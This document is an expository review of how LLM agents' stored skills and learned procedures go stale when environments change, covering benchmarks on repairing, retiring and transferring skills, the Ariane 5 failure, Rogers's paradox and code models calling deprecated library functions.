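To repair a skill, SkillGuard gives a language model the skill, the failed record, the passage, and, if available, the old and new values. The model repaired 25 of the 32 skills that SkillGuard had marked (78%) in a single round. When the researchers told the model only that the skill was outdated, it repaired 2 of 20.

Giving the model a plain description of the change led to 12 successful repairs out of 20 (60%), compared with 78% for SkillGuard, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what changed, so an operator who already has the relevant changelog entry may gain little from converting it into a contract record. Three rounds of self-correction repaired 16 of 20 but used about 18,000 tokens per skill, compared with 10,000 for SkillGuard.

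SkillGuard found and repaired 25 of 42 skills, or 60%, where the total includes the skills it failed to mark. It repaired none of the three skills that relied on an old login method. A new login method can require different steps in a different order, and replacing one value with another can't supply them.

The test for a successful repair was also narrow. It checked only that the document contained the new value and not the old one. The calendar skill would pass once it used `guests` instead of `attendees`, even if the new field required email addresses and the skill still supplied names. A correct repair would fail if it included a note that the field used to be called `attendees`.

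### Updating a set of skills after a release

Open-source projects publish the exact code changes in each release, so an agent that maintains skills for them doesn't have to discover what changed. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this easier task, using 105 releases of 57 projects. For each release, they gave the agent the code changes and a set of skills that was correct for the previous version. The agent had to update whatever was outdated and leave the rest alone.

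For example, version 2.3.0 of Flask, a Python framework for building websites, removed a setting that told the program whether it was running in development or production. In the skill about this setting, rows of a reference table, written instructions and lines of a script all became outdated. An agent that corrected only the instructions would have left the script broken.

The benchmark includes a release only if it made at least one line of its skill set outdated, so it doesn't show how often releases break skills in general. The included releases each made between 5 and 375 lines outdated, with a median of 92.

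To score an agent, let G be the set of outdated lines and R the set of original lines that the agent deleted or changed. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}$$

Suppose 92 lines are outdated. A cautious agent changes 60 lines, 45 of them outdated. Its recall is 49%, its precision is 75% and its F₁ is 59%, and it leaves 47 outdated lines unchanged. A bolder agent changes 260 lines, 70 of them outdated. Its recall is 76%, but its precision is 27% and its F₁ is 40%, because it also rewrote 190 lines that were still correct.

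The six models made both kinds of error:

| Model | F₁ | Precision | Lines changed per outdated line | Runs that reached every affected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 1.01 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 1.01 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 2.84 | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 0.42 | 11% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 0.30 | 10% |

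MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 23% of the outdated lines, and it used up its 50 turns before finishing in 69% of runs. GPT-5.4 changed 75% of the outdated lines, more than any other model, but it also changed many lines that were still valid.

The weaker models often didn't reach the affected files. When the researchers named those files in the prompt for 20 of the hardest releases, average F₁ rose from 33% to 45%, and the best model reached 62%. Even with this help, agents had trouble deciding which lines to change.

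F₁ may understate GPT-5.4's performance, because it counts a harmless rewording of a valid line as an error. Two language models graded the finished skills, and both ranked GPT-5.4 second, ahead of GLM-5.1. However, the graders were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models they ranked highest. GPT-5.4 also produced 26 structurally invalid skill sets in 315 runs, more than any other model. F₁ can overstate performance too, because it counts a change to an outdated line as correct even if the replacement is wrong. Duan and colleagues did not test whether agents could complete tasks with the updated skills.

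Retiring a skill can take less work than repairing it if the agent can get the same information elsewhere. In a small study of ten of these projects, GPT-5.4 attempted one task per project. Its average score out of 10 was 5.9 with neither skills nor source code, 8.7 with valid skills alone, 8.6 with the source code alone and 9.0 with both. It therefore lost little quality without the skills when it could read the source code, but it used about 273,000 tokens per run, compared with 52,000 when working from skills.

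### Retiring skills that don't help

An operator can also retire skills because of poor results, without finding out what changed. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, argue that a library which only grows will eventually harm the agent, because outdated and nearly identical skills crowd out the useful ones in its searches. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write its own skills over 100 rounds of difficult Python exercises. The library held at most 50 active skills, and each skill had a score:

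$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

The program retired a skill once it had at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. On exercises set aside for testing, success rose from 26% at the start to an average of 58% in the last ten rounds. When the program withheld the skills from the agent, success hardly changed.

In another version, the program retired skills after only 20 trials if their score was zero or lower. This left two active skills, and success fell by 2 percentage points over the run instead of rising by 33. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that this was worse than having no skills, but the missed improvement was the larger loss. They attribute the poor result to judging skills on too few trials. However, they also made the threshold stricter, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

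The score may have contributed, because it doesn't account for how the agent performs without the skill. A score of −0.10 corresponds to success in 45% of trials. If the agent solves 26% of the exercises on its own and a skill raises this to 40%, the skill scores −0.20 and the program retires it. Under the stricter rule, the program keeps a skill only if its success rate is above 50%. A fairer score would subtract the success rate on similar tasks without the skill.

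The experiment also provides little evidence that unlimited growth does harm. No version removed both the limit and the retirement rule. Raising the limit to 100 skills produced almost the same average improvement, 32 points, though results varied more between runs. The exercises never changed, so no skill could become outdated.

This rule would react slowly if a skill became outdated, because the score covers the skill's whole history. If a skill succeeded in 180 of its first 200 trials and then failed every time, its score would take 200 more trials to fall to −0.10.

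### Reacting to recent failures

Zhou and colleagues propose TEPA, a system that reacts faster because it also evaluates recent results separately. It files each memory under a key that identifies its subject, such as the kind of task and the type of file. Later results with the same key either support or contradict the memory. TEPA retires a memory if there are at least three recent results and fewer than 34% support it, or if the memory's estimated long-run reliability falls below 30% after five results. Retired memories go to an archive that the agent doesn't search.

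In a simulation of a reversed tool choice, agents with TEPA succeeded in 95% of tasks, compared with 21% for agents with a memory that kept every entry. Most of the remaining failures occurred just after the reversal, before enough contrary results had accumulated. Without the retirement rule, TEPA's success rate also fell to 21%. A version of the test in which the programs processed real files gave nearly the same results.

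Replacing an old entry with a newer one also achieved only 21%. The memory in this simulation stored only successful methods, and the program kept following the old entry and failing, so it rarely produced a success that could replace that entry. Replacement worked much better when new facts arrived as plain statements and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered questions about them. Both replacement and TEPA then reached 89%, compared with 58% for keeping everything. Replacing the old entry may therefore be enough when someone announces a change, but an agent that has to infer the change from its failures needs a rule for dropping the old method before it has found a new one.

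TEPA depends on recognising that two entries concern the same subject. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, success after the reversal fell from 95% to 78%. On a much longer version of the question test, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while a memory that kept everything answered 35% correctly. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out entries before activating them prevented the harm but did no better overall than having no memory.

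Like the score in "Library Drift", TEPA needs accurate results. A silent failure that the harness records as a success will strengthen the outdated entry.

### Deleting a procedure or keeping its old versions

An old procedure can become correct again, for example when a provider withdraws a faulty release or when an agent moves between customers who use different versions of the same service. If the operator has deleted the procedure, the agent must work it out again.

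TEPA's results suggest that an agent with an archive loses little by retiring an entry that later becomes valid again, compared with what it gains while the entry is wrong. The simulation had four phases of 40 tasks, and in the last phase the environment returned to its earlier state. TEPA led the memory that kept everything by 74 percentage points during the reversal but by only 16.7 points over all 160 tasks. A 74-point lead in a quarter of the tasks would produce an overall lead of 18.5 points, so TEPA must have done worse than the other memory in the remaining three phases, by about 2.4 points on average. This loss most likely occurred in the last phase, because the other memory still had the right entry active while TEPA had to reactivate its own.

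In *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the Python experiment, the program never deletes a skill. To retire one, it changes the skill's label and removes it from the agent's searches. It also keeps the skill's results so that it can reinstate the skill, which makes a mistaken retirement easier to correct. Storage is cheap, so even a small chance that the old version will be useful again can justify keeping it.

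The program also saves the whole library after each round. If the success rate stays more than 10 percentage points below its best level for five rounds in a row, the program restores the library from the best round. Restoring is sensible if a bad edit caused the drop. But if the environment has changed, restoring brings back skills that worked before the change and discards any repairs made since. An operator should test the old library in the current environment before restoring it.

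Old versions are most useful if each one records the environment it worked in. The calendar library could keep one procedure for service versions that use `attendees` and another for versions that use `guests`, and the harness could choose between them by reading the current version number. The version number would be part of the applicability condition that most skills lack. If the service doesn't publish a version number, the agent can create a test event and read it back to see which procedure applies.

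The harness has to keep archived versions out of the agent's context, because models often follow an obsolete statement even when the current one is beside it. Deleting a procedure is better than archiving it if it contains a password or personal data. A procedure that never worked has no earlier version worth restoring, although a record of why it failed may stop an agent from writing it again.

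### Testing the library after a repair

A repair can break something that used to work. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that contained a method for calculating bonuses at different income levels. A later edit fixed a real failure but weakened that calculation. In another case, repeated edits produced a skill with 50 rules and 2,930 words, including rules about particular cells such as P6 and Q6. Each rule recorded a real failure, but together they made the library longer and harder for an agent to search.

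Testing only the task that prompted the repair would miss the damage to the bonus calculation, so the operator should also rerun earlier tasks that the skill handled correctly, as long as the environment still supports them. If the library serves several versions of a service, each version needs its own tests. For the calendar skill, the test should read back the participants and start time and compare them with the request. Running the same tasks without the skill shows whether the repaired skill is still worth keeping.

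The operator should run these tests before other agents load the repaired skill. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and revise skills over a series of tasks, found that an incorrect skill in the library often caused errors in later tasks. The strongest libraries in the benchmark usually had one or a few skills that agents revised repeatedly, rather than many narrow ones. Such a library has fewer files to maintain, but a bad edit to one of them affects more tasks.

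## Passing procedures to another agent or workplace

Agents that load a skill from a shared library usually didn't discover the method themselves. They receive the steps, but often not the reasons for them, the alternatives that failed, or the conditions under which the method worked.

Suppose the first calendar agent entered participants by name, and the service dropped everyone outside the company. The agent switched to email addresses. The service also returned an incomplete event if the agent read it back too soon, so the agent began waiting two seconds first. It then saved a skill: "Enter email addresses in `attendees`, wait two seconds, and read back the event."

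A second agent can't tell from this what the pause is for. If it removes the pause to save time, it may see an incomplete event and create a duplicate. If it keeps the pause, it may still be waiting long after the provider has fixed the delay. It also doesn't know that using names failed, so it may try a name when it has no email address. The first agent could have looked this up in its own history.

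### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In its July report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*, an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the accident to software reused from the older Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that had worked well.

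The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The engineers had identified seven conversions that might exceed such a limit, and they protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

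The value became too large, so the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The assumption went untested because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the supplier tested the unit against those requirements. In tests of the whole system, engineers replaced the real units with simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board concluded that testing the real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

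All three kinds of lost information played a part. The reason for running the function after lift-off no longer applied, the velocity condition no longer held, and the engineers had rejected the safer alternative because of a workload limit. Some people had known these things, but the source code contained no explanation of why some conversions were unprotected, and the board found that the volume of other documentation had in effect hidden the decision to leave them unprotected from reviewers. The board recommended identifying the software's implicit assumptions, checking them against the conditions of use, and giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself.

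### Transfer to new tasks, roles and models

Researchers can measure how much less effective a language-model agent's procedure becomes when it is transferred. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this called AFTER. It has 382 workplace tasks, 22 skills and six roles: data engineer, data scientist, generative AI engineer, infrastructure engineer, project manager and software engineer. Automated tests check each result. The researchers adapted 56 tasks from existing sources and wrote 38 themselves, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the other 288.

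The experiment on transfer to new tasks started with handcrafted skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations. Five systems revised these skills after an agent had worked on either one task or five. The table shows the change in the share of tests passed, in percentage points, compared with the original skills.

| System | Learned from one task: same task | Learned from one task: new tasks | Learned from five tasks: same tasks | Learned from five tasks: new tasks |
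|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Memento | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| MemP | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

A large gain on the original task is weak evidence of a gain on new ones. EvoSkill's revisions after one task helped most on that task and did the most harm on others. Learning from five tasks gave an average gain of 4.9 points on new tasks, compared with a loss of 0.2 points after one task. Most of that average gain comes from Hermes, and without it the gain is 1.6 points.

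The paper gives figures on transfer between roles only for the PDF skill. Revising the skill on a role's own tasks raised performance by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. Giving each role the other's revised skill lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Belikova and colleagues explain that project managers use PDF files to write summaries for executives, while data scientists extract data from them. Both kinds of task fit the description "work with PDF files", so an agent that chooses skills by description could easily load the wrong version.

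Skills based on runs by a mixture of models reached 73.1% on test tasks, while skills based on a single model's runs reached between 36.0% and 59.4%. A mixture may help because steps that work for several models are less likely to depend on one model's habits. However, the mixture came from all the models, so it may have included runs by the model that later used the skill, in which case part of the advantage didn't come from transfer between models.

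### Skills written by experts and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with curated skills, with no skills and with skills that an agent wrote. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average success rate on the current set of 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. The tests of self-written skills covered three of these combinations.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
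|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills thus lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. The 1.3-point loss that *SoK* cites apparently comes from an older version of the benchmark. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current version replaced some of the older version's tasks and altered others, so their results aren't directly comparable.

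The self-written condition resembles a handover, because one agent wrote the skill and a fresh agent had to use it. But the researchers had told the first agent not to solve the task, so it wrote down how it expected the work to go. The losses therefore provide little evidence about methods that an agent has already used successfully.

Li and colleagues examined some of the runs with the largest differences. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skill. An unread skill can't mislead an agent, so either these runs are unusual or something other than the skill's content lowered the scores. In Claude Code, both agents worked in the same session, and writing the skill sometimes used up time that the second agent needed for the task.

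One skill that agents did use presented a guess as fact. The task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The first agent wrote in the skill that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. Two later agents ran the script without questioning this, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the grading to accept the millimetre interpretation too. The first agent's reading was therefore defensible, but it should have noted that another interpretation was possible.

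Curated skills probably help less in ordinary use than in this benchmark, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also notes that most tests of skills give the agent the right skill and no earlier memory, whereas a deployed agent has to choose from its library. *SkillBuffBench* will vary both conditions, but its first paper describes only the design.

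The benefit of curated skills also depends on the harness. They raised Claude Opus 4.7's success by 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code, but by 11.1 in the independent harness OpenHands. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in their own developers' harnesses. An operator who moves a library to a new harness should measure the library's benefit again, even if the model stays the same.

In AFTER, by contrast, skills drafted by a language model raised the share of fully solved tasks by an average of 2.7 points across 13 models, while handcrafted skills raised it by only 0.1. AFTER included the skill in the prompt, so the model couldn't overlook it. The skills also differed in scope. The handcrafted database skill covered only converting an unfamiliar database to another format, while the drafted one was a general reference on database queries. The two benchmarks therefore don't settle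 whether people or models write better skills. An operator can learn more by testing a particular skill with the agents that will use it.

### How reuse fails when nothing has changed

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied what happens during a run when an agent uses a skill. They collected records of successful and failed runs and turned them into both a cleaned-up account of what the agents had done, which they call workflow memory, and a skill with preconditions, steps, common failures and a final check. Agents then attempted the same tasks in new runs with the workflow memory, the skill or neither.

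In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with a skill, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. The success rate was 6.1 percentage points higher with skills than with workflow memory (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4). It was 2.8 points higher with skills than with neither, but that interval runs from −2.3 to +8.0, so these runs don't clearly show that skills helped.

A language model sorted the runs by what mainly went right or wrong. With skills, failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. But in 10.0% of runs, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's advice, for example by following a step whose condition wasn't met. With workflow memory, this was the main problem in 0.4% of runs, but 10.6% ran out of time, compared with 4.4% with skills. Long accounts of earlier work seem to slow agents down, while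 short instructions leave them to decide when each step applies. A person checked the categories but not all 528 comparisons, so the percentages are approximate.

One task shows why the reason for a step matters. Agents had to speed up a website's checkout, which requested a user record, some settings and a profile. The profile request needed the user record but not the settings. The agent with workflow memory requested the user record and the settings together, then waited for both before requesting the profile. Its checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The agent with the skill followed the skill's principle that each request should start as soon as the information it needs is available, and its checkout took about 712 milliseconds.

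The study also tested whether a model writing a skill needs to know which earlier runs failed. The model wrote each skill from five runs, with or without labels for success and failure. When three of the five runs had failed, Codex agents did 15 to 21 points worse, depending on the benchmark, with skills written without labels. When all five had succeeded, the labels made no consistent difference. This suggests that records of failed runs are useful only if they are labeled as failures.

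The results for Gemini CLI are harder to interpret. On one benchmark, its success fell from 79% to 42% without the labels, even when all five runs had succeeded. The labels carried little information in that case, so something else probably differed between the two conditions. On all three benchmarks, both agents did worse with skills written only from failed runs than with no experience.

### Copying in a changing environment

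The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) studied a more general form of this problem in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* He used a model of social learning in people and other animals to examine whether a population benefits when some members copy others instead of learning for themselves. His work is not evidence about language models.

In a simplified version, every individual needs the behaviour that suits the current environment. The right behaviour scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour, but learning lowers its score by c. A copier copies a random member of the previous generation, with no reduction in score. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and each change makes every old behaviour permanently wrong.

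Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the average probability that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. The copier is right only if the environment hasn't changed and the individual it copied was right. That individual was either a learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability q:

$$q = (1-u)\,[(1-p) + pq] \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{(1-u)(1-p)}{1-(1-u)p}$$

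Suppose learning reduces a payoff of 1 by 0.3, and the environment changes in 10% of generations. Learners then receive 0.70. When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy a learner, so their average payoff is 0.90. As copiers spread, more of them copy other copiers, whose behaviour may predate the last change. Their average payoff falls to 0.82 when they make up half of the population and to 0.47 at 90%.

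The model assumes that the more successful strategy spreads, so copiers increase until they do no better than learners, at about 74% of the population. Everyone then receives a payoff of 0.70, the same as if nobody had copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox, because people often assume that the ability to copy must make a population better off.

The paradox depends on copiers spreading until their advantage is gone. If someone could keep copiers at half the population, the average payoff would be about 0.76. In the model, copiers also never improve what they copy.

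Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, considered individuals who copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If everyone does this and always recognises a bad copy, the whole population ends each generation with the right behaviour. Individuals pay for learning only after a change, so their average payoff is

$$1 - uc = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.97$$

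before any cost of checking. This is well above the 0.70 that learners receive. A pure copier in such a population would get 0.90, so critical learners keep their advantage as long as checking costs less than 0.07. If it costs more, pure copiers can spread by relying on others to do the checking.

The result also depends on how often individuals recognise a bad copy. If they notice only one bad copy in five and keep the rest, more wrong behaviour passes to the next generation. The same calculation then gives an average payoff of about 0.69, slightly less than they would get by always learning for themselves.

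### What a handover record should contain

The first agent, or the person who approves its skill, can keep most of the missing information in a short record. For the calendar skill, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and how to check success | Create an event with everyone the user named. Read it back and compare the list. |
| Steps and their reasons | Wait two seconds before reading back, because the service returned incomplete events when asked sooner. |
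| Conditions, and how to check them | The service reads participants from `attendees`. Confirm this in the current tool definition. |
| Range of cases tried | Up to 20 participants, all in one time zone. |
| Alternatives that failed | Names instead of email addresses. The service dropped people outside the company (version 3, May 2026). |
| What to do if a condition fails | Read the current documentation. If it doesn't answer the question, ask the user. |
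| Origin | Model, harness, role, date of the last confirmed success, and a link to the full run. |

The range of cases a procedure works for is easy to leave out, because nothing goes wrong within that range. For Ariane 5, a useful record would have included the range of horizontal velocities for which the unprotected conversion was safe. The procedure's origin also matters, because a skill that suits a project manager can make a data scientist's agent worse.

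The entry on what to do if a condition fails addresses a weakness that Li and colleagues found even in curated skills. These skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases they examined, the skill typically prescribed one demanding method without giving its limits or a simpler alternative. They propose that every skill state where it applies, what resources it is likely to need, and what to do instead.

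The record should identify any guesses. In the 3D-scan task, the later agents would have known what to check if the record had included "The file gives no unit; I assumed millimetres". The record should also give the date and the service version for each failed alternative, because a later version of the service may accept names and agents rarely check inherited warnings.

The record also has to be short. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7. These were different tasks with different skills, so length may not be the cause, but the time lost with workflow memory also suggests keeping full histories out of the prompt. The agent can open the linked run if it needs more detail. If a procedure is stored in a model's weights, the developer has to supply the record as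 a separate document.

None of these studies tested a record with all seven entries. An operator can test one by giving the skill to fresh agents, some with the record and some without, in both the original workplace and the new one. The test should include at least one case where a listed condition is false, because agents that read the record but don't act on it would do no better there than agents without it.

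## Reusing a trained model in a changed environment

A developer can write a handover record for a skill by reading the steps in its file, but can't read a procedure stored in a model's weights this way. Each training example adjusts many of the same weights, so a developer can't list the procedures a model has learned, see when it learned each one, or delete one and be sure the others still work.

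These procedures also act as defaults in every new session. If an operator clears the conversation and removes all notes and skills, the agent loses its experience of the task but keeps the habits from its training. This probably explains why Xu and colleagues' agents without experience did much better when January was month 1 than when it was month 0, although nobody had told them to start at 1.

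An operator can only estimate how old such habits are. Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. A model can't have learned from that data about a change that came later. It may also use the old method for something that changed before the cutoff, because its training data contains old examples alongside new ones.

### Code that calls deprecated functions

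The problem is easy to see in code models, because software libraries (collections of ready-made functions) change often and their developers publish the changes. Before removing a function, developers usually deprecate it, meaning that it still works but the documentation names a replacement. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in 2019, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021.

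Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that used either the deprecated function or its replacement, cut each one off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. The models included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, which are now old. When the models used one of the two functions, they chose the deprecated one 25% to 37% of the time.

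The surrounding code had a strong effect on this choice. The models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time when the original code had used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time when the original code had used the replacement. The models had therefore learned both methods. An agent that maintains an old codebase will keep encountering code that makes it more likely to choose the old one.

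The results also varied by library, with models choosing deprecated functions in 50% to 70% of cases for PyTorch but under 20% for NumPy. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to changes like the last PyTorch one, where only the function's location changes and the code around it looks the same. The pattern is loose, however, because models also chose deprecated functions in 20% to 60% of cases for the plotting library seaborn, whose old and new code had the least in common.

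These rates don't show how often the code would fail. Nobody ran it, and the models generally had no information about which library version the user had installed, so the old function could have been the right choice. Between 77% and 91% of the completions used neither the old function nor the new one.

The most successful repair in the study corrected the model's output without changing its weights. A program detected deprecated names as the model wrote, replaced them with the new ones, and let the model continue. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls by the six open models. Someone has to keep the program's list of old and new names current, as with any other stored procedure.

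### Asking for a particular version

Later benchmarks state the library version and run the model's code. *GitChameleon* (2024) did this with 116 problems from 11 Python libraries, and *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) has 328 problems. The rank correlation between model scores on *GitChameleon 2.0* and on SWE-bench, which tests fixes to real software projects, is 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings. With LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, it is 0.21. A model's general coding score is therefore a poor guide to how well it writes code for a specific library version.

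Running the code doesn't show whether it will still work after the next update. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), a baseline model solved 30.5% of problems when solutions using deprecated functions counted as correct, and 22.0% when they didn't. So more than a quarter of its working solutions relied on functions that the library's developers planned to drop. Giving the model retrieved documentation narrowed the difference from 8.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

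*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) tested 17 more recent models on 50 tasks using Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Each request named one of three Qiskit versions. The table shows how often the resulting code passed when run on that version.

| Model | Version 0.43 (2023) | Version 1.3 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
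|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 4% | 13% |

Llama 3.3 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the two later versions came out, and its success fell sharply on both. The other three models have cutoffs after the release of version 2.0 and did best on that version. Newer models are now available, but each will eventually be used with library versions released after its own cutoff.

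The low scores on version 1.3 are harder to explain. Code that GPT-5.4 wrote for version 1.3 in OpenAI's Codex harness passed 25% of the time on that version but 69% of the time on version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz conclude that the model often writes for the newer version, whichever version the request specifies. Their scoring may also contribute, because a program that works but triggers a deprecation warning doesn't count as a pass. The stronger models often failed this way, so some of the failures on version 1.3 may be working programs. Some programs that passed may also be incorrect, because the tests mostly checked that a program returned the right kind of object.

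When code for an older version failed on a newer one, the researchers gave the model the error message and notes on what had changed. The 16 models tested under the same conditions each repaired between 19% and 59% of the programs. Several strong models repaired every program for version 2.0, while several models repaired almost none for version 1.3.

### When the old call still runs

When an old call still runs but returns something different, there is no error message to help. After one Python update, for example, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints 3. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database SQLite. They wanted to know how many wrong repairs would pass a test before release.

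In the main experiment, each repair was a combination of prepared code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair. With typical test inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one input based on the release note reduced this to 6.5%, because that input exercised the behaviour that had changed. The researchers also added wrong repairs designed to look right on typical inputs. Even with the extra input, 17% of these passed, although models rarely chose them.

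When models wrote whole programs, the extra input helped less with the strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on typical inputs, the share that passed fell from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna. The figures for GPT-5.6-luna are uncertain because it produced few wrong programs. An operator who reuses a code model after an update should therefore write a test for each change in the release notes that affects the program, and still expect some errors to get through.

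### Training in one environment and working in another

Developers also train models to act as agents, often with reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested whether the resulting skill carries over to other environments.

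They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five simulated environments, then tested them in all five. WebShop is a shopping website, SearchQA is a set of questions to answer using a search engine, TextCraft is a task of crafting Minecraft items, ALFWorld is a household, and BabyAI is a grid of rooms. The table shows how many points the 7B model gained from this training.

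| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Gains were much smaller in environments not used for training, averaging 3.4 points compared with 41.5 in the training environment.

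Some combinations did much better or worse than this average. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. The same training lowered its ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent's dependence on a list of available actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

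These figures are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a software update, because moving from a grid of rooms to a shopping website changes the goal, the actions and the feedback all at once, while an update usually leaves most of an environment unchanged. They do show that a large gain in the training environment is weak evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere.

Training also helped the agents finish tasks in fewer turns. On BabyAI, the 3B model's average fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2 after training on easy tasks. Like a saved procedure, training reduces the work each task takes. It might also remove steps that would reveal a change in the environment, although the study didn't test that.

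To see how trained agents fail, Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed runs into eight types of error. "Confirmation bias" accounted for more than 10% of errors in every environment, whether or not the agent had trained there. The researchers interpret it as overconfidence, where the agent neglects further checks and doesn't use the environment's responses to reconsider its approach. Agents with outdated experience show a similar failure to check. However, the published comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar environments, not between trained and untrained models, so it doesn't show that training caused the overconfidence.

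Further training in a new environment usually left the old skill intact. When a 7B model trained on WebShop went on to train on TextCraft, its WebShop score barely changed (86.5 before and 86.3 after). It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only on TextCraft. Keeping the old skill is useful if the agent will work in both environments, but it could be a drawback if the new environment replaces the old one, because the old habit may compete with the new one.

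### Training on changed environments

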